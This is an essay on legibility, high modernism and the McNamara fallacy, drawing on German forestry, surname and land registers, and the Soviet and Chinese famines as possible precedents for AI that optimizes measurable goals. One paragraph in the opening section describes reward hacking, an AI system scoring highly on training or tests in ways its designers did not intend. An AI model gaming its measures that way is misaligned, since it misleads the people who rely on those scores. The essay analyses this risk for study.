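# Legibility, high modernism and the McNamara fallacy as precedents for AI that optimizes what can be measured

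## The argument from precedent and the ideas it rests on

Legibility, high modernism and the McNamara fallacy are terms from the study of governments, armies and other large organisations. Legibility is how much an authority can see and count, high modernism is confidence in plans made from above, and the McNamara fallacy is the mistake of ignoring whatever is hard to count. The best-known cases are German foresters who managed woodland for timber, Soviet officials who ran collective farms for grain deliveries, and American commanders in Vietnam who measured progress in enemy dead. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat such cases as precedents for what AI systems may do when people give them goals that are easy to measure.

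In its simplest form, the argument is that large institutions that pursued countable goals did great harm, and AI systems will pursue such goals more effectively, so people should expect similar or worse harm from AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), expects AI to amplify institutional dynamics that "already favor easily-measured goals". *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical reply, restates the comparison more exactly as the claim that easily measured goals are easier than other goals for anyone to optimize, but that the gap is much wider for machine-learning models than for people and their institutions.

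The planner's effectiveness matters to the argument because the historical schemes were never fully enforced. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the source of most of the precedents, the political scientist James C. Scott notes that German foresters could not police large forests. Villagers went on grazing animals, taking firewood and making charcoal there despite the management plan. If such disobedience preserved some of the forest's other uses, a planner who could prevent it would do more damage with the same plan.

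The opposing reading draws on the same history, in which officials and scientists corrected many of these schemes and some schemes that relied on counting did great good. Scott accepts much of this. He writes that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning, and he credits state record-keeping with making public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books (1999), thought Scott conceded far too little. He argued that infant mortality fell dramatically in the modern era almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health replaced folk practice, and noted that Italy's rates on the eve of the Second World War were as high as Uganda's when he was writing.

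Formal measures can also beat the judgement they replace. In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites research in which a statistical rule diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who used the rule to supplement their own judgement usually did worse than the rule alone. Alexander does not claim to know whether the result extends to larger social decisions. His broader defence of formal rules is that they constrain biased people. An official can draw electoral districts to suit his party much more precisely by hand than by choosing among simple algorithms, and outsiders can inspect an algorithm.

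### The shared vocabulary

*Legibility* is Scott's term for the degree to which an authority can see, record and compare the people, land or activity it governs. He illustrates it with beehives. In a straw hive, the bees arranged brood and honey differently every time, and a keeper usually had to drive them off to get the honey, often destroying the colony. In a modern hive, a screen keeps the queen's eggs below and the honey above, and the comb hangs in frames that the keeper can lift out and inspect. The keeper can also judge how much honey the colony needs to survive the winter, so legibility helps the bees too, up to a point. The term is now used beyond the study of the state. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025), a paper about language models, calls something legible to a system when the system can perceive, represent or process it.

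*High modernism* is strong confidence that planners can redesign society and nature from above on scientific principles. Scott distinguishes it from scientific practice and regards it as a faith that borrowed the prestige of science. He observes that its adherents tended to judge order by eye, so they thought an efficient farm or city had to look geometrical. A new manager shows the same attitude on a small scale by rearranging a restaurant kitchen to make the floor plan look tidier, without asking the cooks.

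The cooks have *métis*, Scott's word for practical local knowledge that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. One of them knows, for example, that the left-hand oven burns bread at the back. Scott cites the work-to-rule strike as evidence that formal organisations depend on such knowledge. When employees strictly follow every written rule, production nearly stops because the rules leave out the improvisation that normally keeps the organisation running.

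A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a goal that is hard to measure, as when a person who wants to be healthy counts steps. A proxy can fail by leaving out features that matter (a step count leaves out sleep), or by including them all but combining them too crudely.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. If an employer pays a bonus for steps, for example, someone will attach their step counter to a dog, and the count will no longer reflect how much that person walks.

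The *McNamara fallacy* is treating what people cannot easily measure as unimportant or non-existent. The social researcher Daniel Yankelovich named it in 1971 after Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense for much of the Vietnam War. A man commits the fallacy on a small scale if he gives up his weekly swim because his step counter does not register it. He wrongly concludes from his step count that the swim does not matter. Goodhart's law plays no part in this mistake, because the count is accurate and he has cheated nobody.

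### Six mechanisms of failure

A measure can fail in several ways, which need different remedies. The example of the employer's step bonus is enough to distinguish six of them.

*Omission* occurs when something valuable is lost because the measure leaves it out. Staff who used to swim at lunchtime now walk, which does less for their shoulders and lungs, even though nobody in the scheme has falsified a figure. *Gaming* requires someone, like the dog's owner, who has a reason to improve the figure without improving what it stands for. *Reshaping* goes further than either, because someone changes the world, or the people in it, to fit the measure. The employer closes the pool, lays a walking track and begins to hire people who like walking. Reshaping is central to Scott's account. He compares official records to abridged maps that, when backed by state power, let officials remake much of what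 the maps depict.

Those three mechanisms cause the damage, and the other three explain why it continues. *Blocked correction* means that the people who see or suffer the harm cannot stop the scheme, leave it or get a hearing. An employee with bad knees cannot opt out, for example, and the company doctor's objections reach nobody with the power to act on them. *Uniformity* means that one scheme applies everywhere. If every branch of the firm adopts the same step target, they all make the same mistake in the same year, and there is no other branch to compare them with. *Delayed harm* means that the measure improves before the damage appears. Average steps climb for two years, the managers responsible are promoted, and the knee injuries appear in the third year.

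Neither Scott nor his critics sort the cases this way. The division is a tool for comparing them, and its categories overlap (for the swimmer, closing the pool is both reshaping and blocked correction). It is useful because the cases combine the mechanisms differently. Scott's forest involves omission, reshaping, uniformity and delayed harm, but no gaming by the trees, which Scott notes were not political actors as taxpayers were. An officer who reports enemy dead, by contrast, can inflate the total. The two cases therefore need different remedies, since preventing false reports would not have helped the forest's soil, and an army's casualty returns have no equivalent of planting more varied trees.

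### What a precedent can prove

One well-documented case can show that a mechanism is possible, and often how it worked and how long it took. Sometimes that is enough to justify action. An engineer who learns that one bridge of a certain design has collapsed will want to inspect the others before anyone knows how often such bridges collapse. But one collapse doesn't give her a failure rate, and the argument from precedent includes a claim about rates because it uses the word "expect".

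The difficulty is worst where an author chose the cases because they failed. Suppose, for illustration, that states have launched 1,000 large schemes, and that either 50 or 800 of them ended in disaster. An author who sets out to write about eight disasters will find eight in either case. The reader sees eight failures out of eight whichever number is right, so by Bayes' rule the book leaves the reader's odds between 50 and 800 unchanged. A random sample of eight schemes would be far more informative. Scott's subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, is accordingly modest.

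Seabright stresses the word "certain". He finds two claims in the book and thinks well of only the narrower one, that particular schemes failed because their planners mistook visual neatness for success. The larger claim, that all systematic plans which simplify and generalise will fail, strikes him as either a truism (plans disappoint their keenest supporters) or false. He also complains that Scott never makes clear whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. This is a good objection, and separate from the one about selection. A scheme can do visible damage and still leave people better off than they would have been without it, so a history of the damage alone cannot show whether the scheme failed.

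Storytelling adds another bias, because failures of expertise circulate more easily than successes. Seabright illustrates why with the story of a wealthy couple with no experience of wine-making who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc, followed the advice of two professors and produced wine that critics compared with the great growths of Bordeaux. He reports that nobody who hears the start of the story believes it will end well. His vineyard is also one picked case, though, and doesn't show how often professors are right.

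In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, Alexander makes the same complaint about selection with more examples. He writes that critics of technocracy keep returning to Soviet collective farms, Brasília and the New York planner Robert Moses, and he offers mandatory vaccination, school desegregation and the American interstate highways as schemes that fit the same hostile description. He asks whether Scott's book might be a collection of rare cases that are interesting because they are unusual. The economist Glen Weyl replied in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy* that his own essay, which Alexander was criticizing, had used several examples from outside the usual set, and that calling desegregation a technocratic invention ignores decades of community activism. Weyl has a point about desegregation, and it shows a weakness in arguing from such lists, because a critic can change which schemes count as examples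 by redescribing them.

Vaccination is a success that is harder to redescribe. In nineteenth-century England, tens of thousands of people attended rallies against the smallpox vaccine, but officials overrode them and were right about the vaccine. Since official confidence and popular protest were present in this success as well as in the failures, neither can explain the failures by itself. Finding an explanation requires comparing failures with successes. Scott argues that full disaster needs four conditions together, including an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. This is at least the right kind of explanation, because it predicts which schemes should have escaped disaster. Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) is still sceptical. He points to Japan's Meiji Restoration, which he thinks succeeded wildly by bulldozing civil society and changing everything at once, and he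 finds it unclear when a planner should defer to local knowledge and when to overrule it.

A precedent applies to AI only if the same causes are at work, however similar the stories are. In *High Modernism made our world*, Henry Farrell (2024) sees a marked resemblance between 1960s bureaucrats who planned for "abstract citizens" and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who trusted algorithms to make the world more efficient and harmonious. This resemblance is one of attitude, so it gives a reason to look for the old mechanisms in AI, but each mechanism still has to be checked separately.

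Gaming could recur with AI, but from a different cause. Officials who falsified returns wanted promotion or feared punishment. An AI system needs neither motive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if it does so for the wrong reason. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system gets a high training or test score in a way its designers did not intend. Delayed harm seems a weaker precedent. German foresters took so long to see the harm partly because a single crop of trees could take eighty years to mature, whereas a company can replace a model within months. A long delay would have to come from something else, such as slow changes in the people who use the model. Blocked correction depends on who bears the harm. A dissatisfied customer can often change supplier, but an applicant turned down by a bank's model did not choose that model.

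Omission may be the hardest to judge. Planners used categories and totals partly because they had no way to handle richer information about a whole population. Farrell points out that a language model simplifies the text it learns from but is not a rule or anything like one, and he leaves open whether such models will worsen or ease the problems Scott described. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* explores the hopeful possibility of using AI to make human meaning legible at scale. If that works, the difficulty of handling rich information will cause less omission, but an organisation that has a model read a million detailed complaints may still judge the model and its own staff by a single score.

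## Surnames, land surveys and managed forests: changing the world to make it countable

Changing the world to make it countable often starts with a small administrative problem. In premodern England, nine in ten men had one of six Christian names. Neighbours told men called John apart by trade, home or build, so the same man could be John Smith to one person and John Underhill to another. This worked well enough in a village, but a tax collector could not reliably match a man to an entry in his tax roll. Alexander's review quotes at length Scott's account of how governments dealt with this problem. The account explains how keeping records can change what is being recorded.

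Permanent surnames spread first in places near the tax office. In Tuscany, a third of households declared a second name in Florence, a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Family names did not become fixed in the poorest and remotest districts until the seventeenth century. Colonial governments moved faster. A decree of 21 November 1849 ordered Filipinos to take permanent Hispanic surnames. Local officials assigned names from pages of an alphabetical catalogue, so whole towns had surnames beginning with the same letter. Governor Clavería foresaw that people might ignore the new names, so he ordered teachers to forbid pupils to use any others and told priests and officials to refuse every petition or deed that lacked the official surname. The order to priests and officials probably mattered more, since few children went to school.

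This register was wrong when officials compiled it, because it listed names that nobody used. It became accurate because Filipinos had to use their listed names to file deeds or petitions. Predictions about people can come true in a similar way.

Land registers simplify local rights to land, much as surname registers simplified local naming. Scott imagines a village in which families farm plots during the main season, redistribute them every seven years by family size, and let everyone graze animals on them after the harvest. If a storm fells a tree, the trunk belongs to the family that planted it, the branches go to the nearest neighbours, and any poor villager may take the twigs. Real arrangements could be just as intricate. In the Russian village of Novoselok, a household might farm ten to fifteen scattered strips to have some of every kind of ground, and villagers moved the boundary stakes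 as families grew or shrank.

Older states often avoided such detail by taxing communities as a whole. Scott notes that the Russian "soul tax" nominally fell on every subject, but communities or nobles paid it. In colonial Vietnam, if a community's head tax fell short, the police auctioned whatever they could seize, including buffaloes and furniture. A government that wants to tax individuals needs one name beside each parcel, so the clerk's form has space for only one owner. Even if the clerk intended none of this, the person named can then sell or fence the land, while the widow who had the use of it and the neighbour who gleaned there have no recorded claim.

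Standard measures are a more defensible kind of reshaping. In eighteenth-century France, a pint was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Without a common standard, lords could game the measures. Custom fixed the number of baskets of grain that a peasant owed, so a lord who wanted more grain used bigger baskets. The historian Witold Kula, whom Scott cites, estimated that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Peasants complained about this in the lists of grievances that preceded the Revolution, and the revolutionary decree on the metre presented a single just measure as an old dream of the masses.

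The designers of the French door-and-window tax wanted to tax dwellings by size without sending anyone inside to measure them, so assessors counted the openings from outside. The count was a reasonable proxy for size until peasants began to build and renovate with as few openings as possible. Scott writes that the damage to their health lasted for more than a century. The treasury could easily make up its lost revenue by raising the charge for each opening, but this also gave owners a stronger reason to do without windows. An official who judged the tax by its revenue could have thought it a success throughout.

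Some contemporaries objected to what such counts left out. Late in the eighteenth century, German writers on statecraft began to compare countries in tables of area, revenue, population and livestock. In her chapter of *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (edited by Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider, 1990), Karin Johannisson recounts how professors of an older, descriptive school replied that "there are no columns" for love of freedom, genius or character. Their objection had merit, since counts could be very detailed and still leave out important things. A Swedish parish survey of 1758–9 put the number of trees at 36,733,120 and omitted the churches as unproductive. But the professors' own descriptions served governments no better. The professors failed to identify the discontent behind the French Revolution or to foresee Napoleon's defeat of Prussia, and their discipline withered.

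### Evidence that surveys and registers pay

Ohio provides a direct test of what a simplified map is worth, because nineteenth-century surveyors divided the land there in two ways. Under metes and bounds, owners choose the shapes of their parcels, and a surveyor describes each parcel by its perimeter, using natural features and human structures as markers. Under the rectangular system, surveyors lay out uniform squares on a common grid, regardless of hills and streams. *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Institutions*, an early version of the Ohio research, traces the American grid to the Land Ordinance of 1785, which divided federal land into square-mile sections.

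The economists Gary Libecap and Dean Lueck (2011), in *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions*, treated Ohio as a natural experiment. They found that the grid brought large initial net gains in land value, and that the gains persisted into the twenty-first century. They attributed this to a lower cost of doing business, because a buyer can find a square on a grid from its address alone and neighbours share the same straight lines. Another version, *The Demarcation of Property*, focuses on 22 counties and predicts that a grid will also lead to more land sales, fewer conflicts, and more investment and infrastructure.

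This is strong evidence against the idea that a uniform plan laid over varied ground must do harm. But land prices reflect what buyers will pay, not what earlier users of the land lost. The Ohio surveyors were also creating parcels for individual owners, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when officials replace working village rights with a list of owners.

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang used census returns to compare how legible countries' populations are. Where people do not know their ages, or census-takers guess them, the recorded ages bunch at numbers ending in zero or five. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, a blog article on this research, calls the pattern age heaping. In an accurate census, roughly a tenth of the population should report each final digit, so researchers can score a census by its excess of ages ending in zero or five. Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*,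 a set of study notes on their 2017 paper, gives the total as 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012. Lee and Zhang predicted and found that states with more legible populations did better at taxation and at providing public goods. The direction of cause is harder to establish, because people also report their ages more accurately where schools are good and officials register births, so a state that already works well will tend to score well.

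Research on land registers supports the same conclusion. Broadstreet describes a study in which countries that had these registers when they became democracies later provided better public goods. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combined cross-national statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that information about its people and economy helps a state tax them. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), which studies the land register that France began under Napoleon, argues that the effects of such a register may not reach beyond the local level when political conditions are unstable.

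Accurate records are also useful to whoever takes control of them. Alexander, citing Scott, writes that so few Dutch Jews survived the Holocaust partly because the Netherlands had a very accurate census of how many Jews lived there and where. Officials sometimes saved people by burning census records. Studies of revenue and public services cannot measure this risk, because it depends on who governs next.

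### How German foresters turned trees into accounts

German foresters went further than any tax office in reshaping what they measured, because they could replant the forests. Their motives were money and a fear of running out of wood. Forests were one of the largest parts of a German prince's domain, and wood heated homes, smelted iron and built ships. The Seven Years' War (1756–63) ruined many forests. Henry Lowood, in his chapter of the volume by Frängsmyr and colleagues, quotes a survey of the Palatinate from 1767–76 that found woods so stripped that "hardly a single bird can fly from tree to tree". Meanwhile, rulers were pressing for more people and more industry, both of which needed wood. Few foresters were qualified to deal with these problems, and in Prussia the posts often went to retired soldiers.

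The new managers were trained in the cameral sciences, the university curriculum for officials who ran a prince's finances. One of their first tasks was to define a forest. Villagers grazed animals in the woods and fed them on fallen nuts, and these customary uses had discouraged anyone from drawing a clear boundary. From the 1760s, officials promoted the idea that they could precisely define and objectively study the forest, which for their purposes was a stock of wood. Scott finds the same outlook in Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, whose entry on forests deals almost entirely with useful products, taxes and profits. He adds that virtually any analysis requires some abstraction.

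Foresters originally planned by area. If trees needed thirty years to grow, a forester divided the forest into thirty plots and cut one a year. This was adequate for underwood with a short cycle but failed for tall timber, because equal areas of old trees can hold very different amounts of wood, and a treasury needs to know how much wood it will have to sell. So foresters began to measure volume. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, sent lines of assistants through the woods with birch nails in several colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail of the matching colour into each tree they passed. At the end of the day, Beckmann subtracted the unused nails from the original supply to get the number of trees in each size class, then multiplied each number by the usual yield for that class.

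Mathematicians then replaced much of this counting with calculation. Carl Christoph Oettelt calculated a tree's volume by treating it as a cone. He also measured how much wood was in a cord, the stack in which merchants sold firewood, by having the wood chopped small and measuring the pieces. He found that about 15 per cent of a typical stack was air.

By the early nineteenth century the procedure was systematic, and Heinrich Cotta's 1804 textbook described it most clearly. A surveyor mapped the forest, and an assessor measured the trees on a sample plot and averaged the results. Foresters used such averages to define the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, and to compile "experience tables" that gave, for example, the amount of wood in a typical sixty-year-old pine on good soil for a given height and girth. The assessor could then scale up from the tree to the stand and the forest, add expected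 growth, schedule the felling and put a monetary value on the whole. The mathematician Johann Hossfeld argued that one man might need years to count every tree, whereas a dozen careful observations could give a useful formula. The foresters assumed that differences between individual trees would cancel out in the total, and the compilers of the tables generally ignored differences between regions.

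These men planned far ahead. Georg Hartig's rule was to deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood every year, and one of his fold-out plans ran into the twenty-first century. He protected the future supply of the wood he measured, but his tables had no column for the soil's nutrients or the villagers' pigs.

Up to this point the standard tree was an average that matched few real trees in a mixed wood of many ages. It would match most of the trees in a plantation of one species, all planted in the same year. Nineteenth-century foresters created such plantations by clearing a block of woodland and replanting it with spruce or pine. Lowood writes that these even-aged, single-species forests eventually turned the standard tree "from abstraction to reality". In Cotta's example, irregular woodland became a neat chessboard over the decades. This layout let foresters arrange the blocks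 so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind.

Financial theory pushed in the same direction. Under the "soil rent" method, foresters charged interest on the value of the land and calculated which species, felled at what age, would earn the highest return on it. This was usually Norway spruce, and owners cleared native hardwoods and mixed stands to plant it. For decades the results looked excellent. The forester Franz Heske, writing for Americans in 1938, praised a century in which depleted woods had become well-managed forests "with steadily increasing yields". Other countries, beginning with France in the 1820s, copied the German system.

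### How far the forests failed

Popular retellings of the story end in collapse. In Alexander's summary, eighteenth-century Prussians replace their forests with grids of identical spruce, which grow up stunted after a generation. Scattered Thoughts, a reader's notes on Scott's book, says the forests began to die within a century. In Scott's own version, as condensed by the study guide SuperSummary, after the second rotation (the second crop of trees on the same ground) nutrient cycling in the soil broke down, yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent, and the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", entered the German language.

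The retellings date the uniform plantations too early. The eighteenth-century pioneers were mainly measuring and planning, and the plantations came in the nineteenth century. The retellings also overstate the health of the woodland that the plantations replaced, much of which was already in poor condition after war and heavy use. The alternative to scientific forestry may have been further decline, which is relevant to the comparison that Seabright found missing from Scott's book.

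The figure of a 20 to 30 per cent loss comes from Richard Plochmann, a forestry professor at Munich who lectured in Corvallis, Oregon, in the 1960s. In *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969), he said that German foresters grew spruce and pine on rotations of roughly 80 to 120 years. On that schedule, a stand planted in 1820 would be felled between 1900 and 1940, and its successor between 1980 and 2060. Few second crops from the main period of planting can therefore have reached maturity when he spoke. Foresters can judge a growing stand by its height for its age, so Plochmann may well have been right about the spruce he knew. But his figure is one expert's summary, and it does not show that German forestry as a whole lost that much of its output.

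Plochmann thought single-species planting suited some trees. German foresters had planted Douglas fir, an American tree, in small groups among native species so that a new disease could not destroy a whole stand. The firs outgrew their neighbours, stood above them "like little towers or chimneys", and blew down in storms. Because Douglas fir naturally forms large single-species stands after fires, he recommended planting it that way in Germany. But he recommended mixing Japanese larch with beech to protect the soil.

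Scott's use of *Waldsterben* is harder to defend, because the word is no evidence that spruce plantations had exhausted their soil. Bate, in *Great forest rescue*, dates the German headlines about dying forests to the early 1980s. Behm, Becker and colleagues report in *Concept for the Conservation of Forest Genetic Resources* that by February 1985 the upper house of parliament had passed a resolution on conserving the genetic diversity of forest trees, and the federal government had an action programme called "Save the Forests". The argument at the time was chiefly about air pollution, and beech, a native hardwood, suffered as well as the conifers.

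Foresters themselves had noticed trouble much earlier. Lowood writes that natural disasters, which he blames largely on strict reliance on single species, provoked resistance within the profession. By the end of the nineteenth century, Karl Gayer and others were calling for a return to natural diversity, but kept scientific forestry's measuring techniques and its principle of sustained yield. The forests changed slowly. Bergen, Behrndt and Pfister report in *Germany* that conifers still covered 69 per cent of West German forest in the mid-1980s, with spruce, fir and Douglas fir alone making up 42 per cent. Later inventories show a rising share of deciduous trees.

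The first results from European research stations, which date from the 1870s and followed experimental plots for decades, showed that pure stands of Norway spruce and Douglas fir were far more productive than any mixture on many temperate and northern sites. Some advocates of mixed forest had expected it to produce more wood. These results do not settle whether a second crop of spruce grows worse than the first, which is difficult to test. *Growth dynamics in a changing environment*, a study of permanent plots in south-western Germany, found that the growth of spruce stands varied considerably over time. Differences between crops grown a century apart may therefore reflect changes in climate as well as soil.

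Evidence from plantations outside Germany gives Scott's claim little support as a general rule. *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* (Powers, 1999) reviewed plantations around the world and concluded that obvious declines in productivity are rare and result from poor soil management. Powers worked for the United States Forest Service, which has an interest in plantations, but he also identified a weakness in the evidence. Most historical figures for forest growth are based on measurements of trunks, the part that sells. Weeding and wider spacing can put more of a site's resources into trunks without improving the site. Timber yields could therefore hold up for some time on deteriorating soil, so rising yields like those Heske praised cannot rule out the damage Scott described.

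Even an accurate measure of timber yield leaves out the other things people want from a forest. By 1969 Plochmann thought that timber was becoming less important in Germany, and recreation and landscape protection more so. Yet the Bavarian forest service spent nothing on recreation because, he said, it never asked parliament for the money. He and other young foresters had raised the problem ten or fifteen years earlier, and their superiors had dismissed them as revolutionaries. This is a small example of blocked correction, and it happened in a democracy among people who knew the forest well.

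The heaviest recent losses have come from drought and bark beetles, especially since 2018. In *Fichtenherkunftsversuch von 1962 und IUFRO-Fichtenherkunftsversuch von 1972*, a report on spruce trials, Liesebach, Rau and König (2010) note that foresters had planted the species far beyond its natural range. According to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025), spruce stocks fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022, the period covered by the fourth German forest inventory. That was a loss of roughly 200 million cubic metres, leaving just over a billion. Pine, which foresters also planted in large uniform stands, gained 24 million. The contrast suggests that planting the wrong species on a site did more harm than uniformity alone, although uniformity left vast areas of spruce vulnerable at the same time. Nineteenth-century planners could not have foreseen the changing climate,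 but a more varied forest would have spread the risk. Timber-Online expects spruce timber to remain plentiful until 2035, but both stocks and supply to have halved by 2050. Sawmills may therefore have enough spruce for years after the forest has begun to shrink.

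## Collective farms, resettled villages and planned cities, 1928 to 1976

Soviet collective farms did far more harm to people than spruce plantations, and they failed within about three years, whereas a plantation's faults could take decades to appear. The government began forcing peasants into the collective farms in late 1929, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60 per cent of rural households belonged to one. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, cite estimates that between 5 and 10.8 million people died in the famine that followed.

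The first Soviet Five-Year Plan, published in 1928, set each province one target for its grain harvest and another for procurement, the grain it had to deliver to the state. The state used procured grain to feed the towns, exported some and stored some. Large farms made procurement easier, whether or not they raised output. Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that officials could search one farm's granary more easily than a hundred households. They could then take everything above subsistence, which left peasants little reason to grow more than they needed to eat. Scott likewise argues that collectivization failed at farming but succeeded at getting grain out of the countryside.

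Collectivization also destroyed things that no grain target covered. Peasants who had to surrender their animals often ate them first, or neglected them afterwards. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42 per cent and cattle by 40 per cent. The farms lost draught power and manure, and villagers lost the animals they used to slaughter in bad years. The government also exiled about two million kulaks, supposedly rich peasants who were often the more productive farmers.

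Officials exaggerated the published harvest figures, which served as proof that the policy was working. Markevich and his co-authors therefore estimated the harvests from the grain that the state collected, which officials had counted directly. They divided this amount by the share of the harvest it represented, which they took from planners' classified report to the highest officials. By these estimates, Ukraine's harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 16.8 million in 1931 and 9.1 million in 1932. The state took 7.7, 7.3 and 4.2 million tons in those years, so its share rose from a third to 46 per cent.

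After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about half a kilogram of grain per person per day and needed an estimated 0.78. If the state had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in the republic could have had 0.79 kilograms. The other republics had grown enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not lower procurement. Hungry peasants ate their seed, which made the next harvest smaller. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas. He reduced the initial targets but pressed officials to collect as much as they could, and in December the leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists in the party of sabotage. When villages missed their quotas, officials seized their other food as punishment. In January 1933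 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop starving peasants from leaving. This was a clear case of blocked correction, because people could neither change the policy nor escape it.

### Who died in the Soviet famine

Historians have long disagreed about why Ukraine suffered so much. Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argued that it suffered because it was a grain region with a bad harvest, and that Soviet policy had no bias against Ukrainians as such. Markevich and colleagues tested this with records from 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. No systematic records give deaths by ethnicity, so they compared provinces by the share of Ukrainians in the 1926 census.

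An entirely Ukrainian province would have had an estimated 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1933 than a province with no Ukrainians but the same weather and urbanization. The normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. The size of the harvest did not explain the difference. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas, with a gap of 18 percentage points between entirely Ukrainian areas and those with no Ukrainians. The link between Ukrainian population and deaths also appears among districts within the same province, but not in the famine of 1892.

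They calculate that famine deaths in the three republics would have been 77 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, and they attribute about half of the total bias to procurement. The percentages are rough, since the model yields only 2.26 million famine deaths, well below most estimates even after adding the 1 to 1.5 million deaths in Kazakhstan, which the study leaves out. The pattern is still hard to explain by harvest failure alone, though it does not settle what Stalin intended. Naumenko notes that historians have found no document in which he sets out a plan to target an ethnic group, and she thinks government policies created the famine but were not necessarily meant to.

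A faulty measure explains only part of this. Officials found it hard to judge how little grain the most productive areas had in 1932, and they suspected peasants of hiding grain. With better figures, some officials might have taken less. But the count of procured grain was accurate, and grain was what the government wanted. Even with more accurate figures, the borders would have stayed closed and the bias against Ukrainians would have remained.

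The government later corrected the scheme by tying quotas to the area each farm was supposed to sow, which made them more predictable, and by letting peasants keep gardens and livestock and sell what remained after deliveries. Death rates returned to trend in 1934, although collectivization continued until it included every peasant. This suggests that the way the state took grain, and the lack of any other food, caused more of the deaths than the size of the farms.

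### False harvests and fixed quotas in China

False reports did more of the damage in China. In 1957 and 1958 the Communist Party purged nearly half a million alleged rightists, many of them officials who had accepted Mao Zedong's invitation to criticise the party. Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid growth in farm and industrial output. Local officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites". *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that such reports overstated the national harvest by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959.

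The government told officials to collect 80 to 90 per cent of any surplus. An official who had invented a surplus therefore had to find real grain to match it. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state collected rose by 40 per cent while output fell by 13 per cent. When officials could not find the grain, they accused farmers of hoarding, searched their homes and denied them rations. Estimates of the number of people who died between 1959 and 1961 range from more than 16 million to 45 million.

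He and Wu argue that officials exaggerated because they feared another purge. Across about 1,400 counties, they found that where there had been more purge victims, officials were more likely to inflate their figures and took more grain, and more people died. Since something else might explain both the purges and the deaths, He and Wu also used the date Communist forces occupied each county during the civil war. Counties that happened to come under party control later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality. But other researchers have found that provinces taken late also tended to get more zealous leaders, which weakens the test because those leaders could have raised deaths apart from any effect of the purges.

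Ambition may have mattered as well as fear. In 2011 James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provinces governed by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces governed by alternate members, who ranked below them and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, corresponding to about 1.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people. They wrote that political rank alone explained nearly 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

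Those numbers are no longer safe to rely on. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (American Political Science Review, 2023), the journal's expression of concern about the article, warns that errors may make the core findings unreliable. The article's authors told the journal that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared only leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average gap between all alternate and all full members. This supports the idea that career incentives mattered, but it is not independent confirmation.

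Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain the famine without assuming that anyone lied. They calculate that the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day after procurement in 1959, and that 804 would have been enough to prevent mass deaths. If that is right, the food must have been very unevenly distributed. Across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where farmers produced more grain per head, a pattern that did not appear in other years.

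Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from productive regions and fixed its quotas before the harvest. Suppose planners expect 300 kilograms of grain per person in one region and 220 in another, and want to leave 200 in each, so they set quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests then come in 15 per cent low, at 255 and 187. If officials still collect the full quotas, the more productive region keeps 155 kilograms per person, less than the 167 left in the other.

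Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so planners used figures that were at least two years old. Because the period's statistics are suspect, Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, geography, rural population and land area. They conclude that inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. Their measures of political zeal, including the number of people purged and the spread of communal dining halls, added little to the explanation.

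These accounts imply different remedies. If quotas followed the latest reports, honest reports would have saved lives. If quotas followed old harvests, even honest reports would have arrived too late, and the remedy would have been a rule that automatically lowered deliveries when a harvest fell. Both accounts could be partly right. The state's share of the harvest rose quickly in the years before the famine, and exaggeration in those years may have raised the figures that planners later used.

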